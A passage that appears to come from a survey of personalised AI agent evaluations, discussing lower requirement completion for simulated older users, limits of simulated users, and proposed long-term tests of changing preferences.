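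### Unfamiliar users and changing habits

An agent that works well for its developers may work less well for people who explain themselves differently. In the persona study by Li and colleagues, agents met 50.4% of the original requirements for experts but only 40.2% for older users. One reason is that older users left more requirements unstated, which was the main cause in 22.9% of the runs that lost points, compared with 6.2% for experts. Model rankings also changed with the requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second of nine on the original requests but seventh on those of older users.

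Telling the agent about the user did not solve this. When GPT-6 Astra could see each user's profile, it gave older users shorter answers, and it met 7 percentage points fewer of their requirements on tasks that involved finding information. Perhaps these users wanted shorter answers, in which case completing the task again conflicts with serving the person. But the users were simulated, and their profiles may reflect stereotypes. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated users of another benchmark. The simulated users had been more polite and verbose than the people, and had given more complete information at the start, so real people may leave even more for an agent to work out.

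None of the studies in the table followed people who relied on an agent for weeks. The phone logs cover one or two months, but they record what people did on their own, and agents were tested on those records afterwards. People might behave differently with an agent. A user who gets an acceptable lunch every day may stop checking the order, and the history the agent learns from would then fill up with its own choices.

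Logs contain some natural changes in preference, and the LongNAP and PersonalAlign studies both tested agents on each user's later records. But an agent may do badly on these records because the user's habits changed or because the later requests were unusual, and a single score doesn't show which. The ten iPrefBench tasks with a changed preference test this more directly, but they involve one invented user whose changes, such as a switch from window to aisle seats, are clear from the history.

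A better test would follow real users for several months and ask them now and then whether their preferences had changed. It would need to measure how many bookings an agent takes to notice a real change and how often it mistakes an exception for a change. An agent that switches to aisle seats after one aisle booking would do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.
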